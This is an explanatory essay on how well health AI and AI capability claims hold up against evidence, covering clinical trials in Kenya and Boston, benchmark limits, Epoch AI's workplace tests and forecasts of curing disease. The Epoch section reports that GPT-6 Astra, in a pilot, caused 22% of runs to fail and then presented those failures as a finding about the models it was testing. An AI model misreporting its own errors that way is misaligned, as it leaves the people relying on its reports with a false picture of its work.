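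*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, but independent doctors judged the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

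*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a stricter test. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their patients for 14 days. The primary endpoint was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

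| Result | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions and deaths | 14 | 17 |
| Patients with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 76% | 79% |

A panel of doctors also reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the tool group's records better. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high, and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high.

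### How both Penda results can be true

The two studies mostly measured different things. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. These figures and the percentage reductions imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about a third of visits without the tool, and treatment errors in more than half. Yet only about 4% of patients seen without the tool said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors reviewers counted, such as an unnecessary medicine or a missing follow-up plan, therefore did no harm that a patient would notice within days. Many ordinary infections clear up whatever the clinician prescribes.

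Reviewers in both studies also judged care from the written record. AI Consult points out missing entries, and in the trial officers could copy its suggestions into their notes, so it can improve the record more than the care. The trial gives some support to this, because officers with the tool did not treat feverish patients or diagnose high blood pressure any better. But they spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the tool's running cost of 4 cents.

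The officers often did not follow the tool's advice. The panel examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 20% in full and 57% in part. In the 2025 study, the tool's effect had grown after Penda began actively encouraging its use, but the trial offered no extra incentives. Improvement was also hard to show at Penda because an earlier system of simple reminders had already raised its clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%.

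The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The team had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. With 94 failures expected in each group, the gap between the groups would typically vary by about 14 by chance (the square root of 94 + 94), so only a gap of about 27 would be distinguishable from chance. If the tool really prevented 16% of failures, matching the reduction in diagnostic errors, the tool group would have about 79 failures instead of 94. A trial of this size would miss that difference of 15 about four times in five. Detecting a 16% reduction four times in five would take roughly 28,000 patients in each group, and more after allowing for the fact that patients of the same officer tend to have similar results.

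The tool group had more failures, but the trial's main estimate, which adjusts for clinic and officer, favours the tool. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the tool group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. Comparisons within individual clinics favoured the tool in 14 of 16. That is promising, but an estimate that changes direction with adjustment needs a larger trial to confirm it. The trial provides stronger evidence against a large benefit, since it suggests that the tool prevents at most about 13 failures per 1,000 patients.

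### Trials with newer models

Google has run the two most informative recent trials with patients, both using its Gemini 2.5 models. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. A hundred patients with an upcoming urgent appointment typed out their problem to AMIE, which asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's record. AMIE's suggestions had included it in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions had included it in 75%.

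These patients had real symptoms and, like the Oxford participants, typed for themselves. AMIE's design may explain much of the better result. It kept a running list of what it still needed to know and summarised its understanding so that the patient could correct it. Reviewers rated AMIE's and the doctors' lists of diagnoses about equally good without knowing which was which, but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and better value for money. Unlike AMIE, the doctors could examine patients. They also received AMIE's conversation before the visit, so the study did not compare AMIE with unaided doctors. AMIE's list of diagnoses may also have influenced some of the final diagnoses in the records.

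A doctor watched every conversation between Google's AI chatbot and patients in the study and never had to stop one. Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, announced the study's journal publication in October. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Even with no safety stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100, so the result cannot justify removing the supervising doctor.

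Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, addressed the problem that the Oxford team had found. Between November 2025 and May 2026, they tested an assistant in the Google Health app that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned participants to either a plain chatbot or one instructed to gather the patient's background, explain what to expect, and draw up questions for the doctor. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so any difference came from the instructions.

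The structured assistant did better than the plain chatbot. Among its users, 73.8% felt prepared for their visit and 81.4% felt confident about what to ask, compared with 57.0% and 67.1% of the chatbot's users. Doctors who did not know the study's design rated 67.2% of the structured assistant's completed sessions as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the chatbot's. Both versions scored high on safety. These results are direct evidence that a developer can improve a health assistant by changing how it conducts the conversation, without using a more capable model.

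The study provides weaker evidence on whether the assistant improves care. Of the 5,960 people randomised, only 802 had a qualifying conversation, and users completed the survey after about half of those conversations. The doctors' ratings of a session did not significantly correlate with how well prepared the patient felt, so at least one of the two is a poor guide to how useful the session was. A follow-up survey two weeks later received responses about only 95 conversations. Everyone in the study used AI, so the study cannot show whether the assistant works better than a printed list of questions. Such a list costs almost nothing, and earlier research found that it makes patients ask more questions.

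## What the record implies for current capability claims

Researchers at Mount Sinai could test ChatGPT Health two days after its launch because anyone with an account could enter a case. Outsiders seldom had that chance in the 2010s. iCarbonX kept its forecasting software private, and hospitals generally had to get Watson for Oncology from IBM before their doctors could compare its advice with their own. Everyone else had to judge the companies' public claims about what their AI systems could do from what the companies chose to publish.

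### How much companies publish

John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues have counted companies' research papers twice. In 2019, as MedTech Dive reported, they found that 22 of 47 healthcare companies valued above $1 billion, including 10 of the 18 that were still private, had no highly cited papers (those with at least 50 citations). They had searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for anything the companies had helped to write. Muoio reports in *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* that the team also found no significant link between a company's valuation and its publications.

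The team's second survey, posted as a preprint in 2026, covers all 317 AI companies that were worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. This time a paper counted only if its first or corresponding author worked at the company, which usually means the company led the work. Xu (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese newspaper article on the preprint, that more than half of the companies had no such paper. The top 5% of companies received over 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. Even at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, only eight people had published five or more qualifying papers.

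The two tests measure different things, though their results look alike. A company with a dozen sound but little-noticed papers would fail the 2019 test and pass the 2026 one.

Neither count measures whether a product works. 23andMe led the 2019 survey with 107 papers, including 16 of the 34 highly cited papers from companies that were still private, but its reports could be of little use to a customer. The 2026 count also misses much of what AI companies release, since they tend to announce models in blog posts and technical reports, sometimes with the code or the model itself. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told the newspaper that the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether outsiders get enough material to check the work.

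Ghosh is right about checking what a model can do, but outsiders cannot see what millions of users did after reading its answers. Only the company has those conversations, and even it usually doesn't know what happened to the user's health. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported on a study that found that AI companies withhold key information.

Companies have reasons for publishing so little. Nur Ahmed, who studies the AI industry at the University of Arkansas, pointed out that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Ioannidis doubted that investors could assess the evidence even if they saw it in private. He told MedCity News (*Health unicorns’ valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds*) that even investors with medical degrees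 or doctorates may not understand the science in a particular proposal. He said he usually relies on specialists to review papers for the journal he edits.

### Why the 2010s are a warning

Companies still present test scores as if they were real-world results. Babylon did this with 51 exam questions. The tests are much harder now. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a 2026 model, lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems) and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (reasoning in unfamiliar environments). Those scores show real ability, but they don't measure how the model would do with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

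*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why AI models' test scores overstate their usefulness. Test designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, without comparing either with a competent person. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye work for Epoch AI, a research group that also reviews other people's tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epoch AI announced the results of eight reviews, in which it verified one test, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four.

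Demonstrations are even easier to misread. If a tool succeeds on average once in 100 attempts and its makers run it 300 times, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one success to show an audience. Wang Jun's burdock tea and the late-night coffee were demonstrations of this kind. Both may have been genuine, but nobody outside the company knew how many other findings had not held up.

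Large investments can also be mistaken for evidence. In GeekWire's *The Virgin Unicorns*, a 2026 column, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni compares highly valued AI companies that have no revenue with biotechnology start-ups. Both may need a decade to produce anything. But biotechnology investors provide money in stages, each tied to a scientific result, and expect most candidates to fail, so their funding is some evidence about the science. AI investors mostly don't impose such conditions, so their funding is evidence of little beyond their confidence.

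Companies' target dates for AI have also been a poor guide to when they deliver. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, describes a database that includes 239 public promises about AI with a target year. Companies kept about 10% of them on time. For the rest, the typical wait so far is 3.7 times as long as promised. Self-driving cars account for 95 of the promises, and developers kept six of those.

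The collection favours prominent companies and bold statements. A claim that misses its date can also come true later, as when driverless taxis eventually reached several cities. But a buyer or patient who had planned around the original date of such a claim would have been badly wrong.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general account of such delays in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate progress in what models can do from the development of useful products, and both from the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. On their account, adoption should be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is Epic's first sepsis model.

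A model may be able to do a job but not dependably, partly because errors accumulate across steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step job correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), if errors at different steps are independent and nobody corrects them. Such a model still needs supervision, even though it can do every step.

Health chatbots fit only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's account. They are right that evidence of benefit arrives slowly, as the inconclusive trial in Kenya shows. But people began asking ChatGPT about their symptoms without waiting for that evidence, since they didn't need approval from the kind of committee that can delay a hospital's purchase.

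### Why current AI may be different

Watson for Oncology advised only on certain cancers, and Babylon's chatbot left out whole areas of medicine. A current language model accepts questions about any illness, including a doctor's shorthand or a patient's rambling account, without anyone first converting them into structured data. Several problems that hampered the earlier ventures, such as reading messy notes and absorbing new guidelines, are now much smaller.

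Developers also improve their models within months. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models could barely beat the strategy video game Slay the Spire in the spring of 2026, but by October they were winning more than nine runs in ten at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so models could have learned its strategies from the internet. To check this, Epoch's researchers tested them on the sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting and 17% at the original's, although the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 95% and 85% at those settings. The sequel served roughly as an external validation, and the ability carried over to it.

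AI's progress in mathematics is the strongest evidence against applying the lessons of the 2010s mechanically. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved some of the field's most famous open problems. Unlike the clues that IBM's Watson answered on *Jeopardy!*, these problems had no known answers beforehand.

Sceptics who expected AI to disappoint again have sometimes been wrong. In *「超知能」近づく？*, Gebru and Bender (2026), two prominent critics of the industry, argue that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they appeared, but the autumn's proofs have made that doubt out of date. Their other complaint has held up better: they object to companies that describe a model as having run out of control, because this shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

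In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a widely quoted critic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue rose from $165 billion that year to $201 billion in 2025. This growth shows that doubts about a technology can't replace evidence about a company, though it doesn't show that Meta's AI works. Luu had earlier found that futurists' predictions were also mostly wrong.

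### Answers that can be checked at once

The arithmetic that makes demonstrations misleading also helps explain how AI can solve open problems. Suppose the tool that succeeds once in 100 attempts writes mathematical proofs. If it writes them in a formal language, in which every step follows fixed rules, a computer can check them. The tool's makers can run it 300 times, let the checker discard the failures, and have a 95% chance of getting at least one correct proof. The failed attempts use some computing time but harm nobody.

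Nobody can check a forecast of a healthy person's illnesses when it is made. If software produced 300 different forecasts for a resident of Dongtai, one of them might be right, but no checker could identify it in 2026. The resident would have to act on one forecast now without knowing whether it was the right one.

Quick checks also help improve the models. Developers can have a model attempt millions of problems, reward it for correct answers and repeat the process a week later. A company that learned only from its own five-year forecasts would get two rounds of correction in a decade. Old records shorten the wait, as they did for Delphi-2M, but only if they include the right measurements.

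Progress in mathematics or programming is good evidence about health tasks that resemble them, such as spotting a blocked artery in a brain scan, where someone can check the answer within hours. It is much weaker evidence about lifelong forecasts and wellness advice. Better reasoning may help scientists find new warning signs in existing data, but it cannot predict the part of illness that is due to chance and later events.

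### How the benchmark leaders did at ordinary work

Office work is harder to check than a proof but easier to check than a health forecast, because a colleague can usually judge it within a day but no program can do so reliably. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed trying AI on tasks that people do regularly and repeating the exercise as models improved. When he tried this on Epoch AI's own work in February 2026, the AI failed on every task.

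The October version used 11 tasks in five areas, including designing graphics, investigating data centres and planning research. Each of six models received about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

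Hong and colleagues count that as failure, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. They also warn that meeting 65% of the standards does not mean handling 65% of the difficulty, because the models tended to meet the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee who did this could mislead the whole team with a report that looked competent.

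Epoch repeated the comparison in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Those two have nearly equal index scores, but on Epoch's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

| Model | Month of the report | Average share of the standards met |
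|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 82% |

The table gives some support to both sides of the argument. One family of models gained 17 points between reports, which no venture of the 2010s could match, while the other gained nothing. However, Epoch may not have kept the tasks identical. It had also dropped a simple chart-making task before the October report because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and that work is now partly automated.

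The study used eleven tasks from one small research organisation, so it cannot represent all office work. Its conditions were also harsher than a real job in one way, because a new employee gets comments on a first draft. The study is still closer to what a buyer needs to know than any exam score. Hospitals could copy the method by giving a model last month's referrals and the background a new doctor would have, then grading its work as they would grade the doctor's.

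### Six questions to ask about a claim

Most of the claims from the 2010s would have looked weak if investors, hospitals or journalists had insisted on answers to these questions:

1. What would count as a wrong answer, and how soon could an outsider know? Wang never said what would count as one for his "crystal ball", even for the cup of coffee.
2. Who chose the test cases, and which ones did they leave out? Babylon's doctors saw only invented patients whose conditions its chatbot covered.
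3. How well does the cheapest alternative do? Arivale never compared its programme with coaching that used no genome or gut bacteria data.
4. Has anyone with nothing to gain tested the same version where people will use it? Before the Michigan team published its study of Epic's sepsis alert, hundreds of hospitals had already switched the alert on.
5. Did the people who used it end up healthier than similar people who didn't? IBM offered concordance and the number of patients "supported".
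6. What result would the company accept as failure, and did it say so beforehand? Andrew Norden advised IBM against a rigorous study because the answer might embarrass it.

These questions come from people who already know how the ventures turned out, so they fit the failures. A fairer test is to apply them to the companies that did better. HeartFlow could have answered the first three early on, because doctors could check its estimate with a wire in the artery, but for years it had no good answer to the fifth. A young company with no data on patients' health is therefore not necessarily a bad one, but it should not claim to improve their health. Good answers make a claim possible to check, but GRAIL could answer all six questions about Galleri and its trial still missed the primary endpoint.

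On 15 August 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it would be possible to "cure most human disease in ~5-10 years". Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, compares this with a forecast by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in April 2025 thought the end of disease might be within reach in "the next decade or so". Pearlman jokes that the estimate did not age in the 16 months between them. That is a little unfair, since the two men made separate forecasts and their dates overlap. A better test is whether either man changes his own date.

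The main difficulty arises with the first question, because the prediction's wording is ambiguous. "Possible to cure" might mean that patients are cured, that regulators have approved the drugs, or that scientists know how to make them. "Most human disease" might mean most of the thousands of named diseases or most of the illness that people suffer. The same events in 2036 could make Amodei right or wrong, depending on the reading.

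The third question is what would happen at the ordinary pace of drug development. According to Etzioni's column, a new drug takes about ten years and $1 billion to develop, and under 10% of candidates at the laboratory stage reach the market. At that pace, a cure on sale in 2036 would have to be in development already. If one in ten candidates succeeded, a disease would need seven independent candidates for about an even chance of at least one approved drug (1 − 0.9⁷ is 52%), and few approved drugs are cures.

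Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI making drug development much faster, more successful or both. Designing a molecule is the part that most resembles mathematics, because a laboratory can test many candidates and discard the failures. Testing whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years still takes about ten years, unless researchers agree on an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

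The second, fourth and fifth questions cannot be answered yet because the claim is about the future and there is no product to test, which leaves the sixth. Amodei could name 20 common diseases now and say how many should have a curative treatment in large human trials by 2030. If only two or three had one by then, it would already be clear that most diseases were very unlikely to have a cure on sale by 2036.
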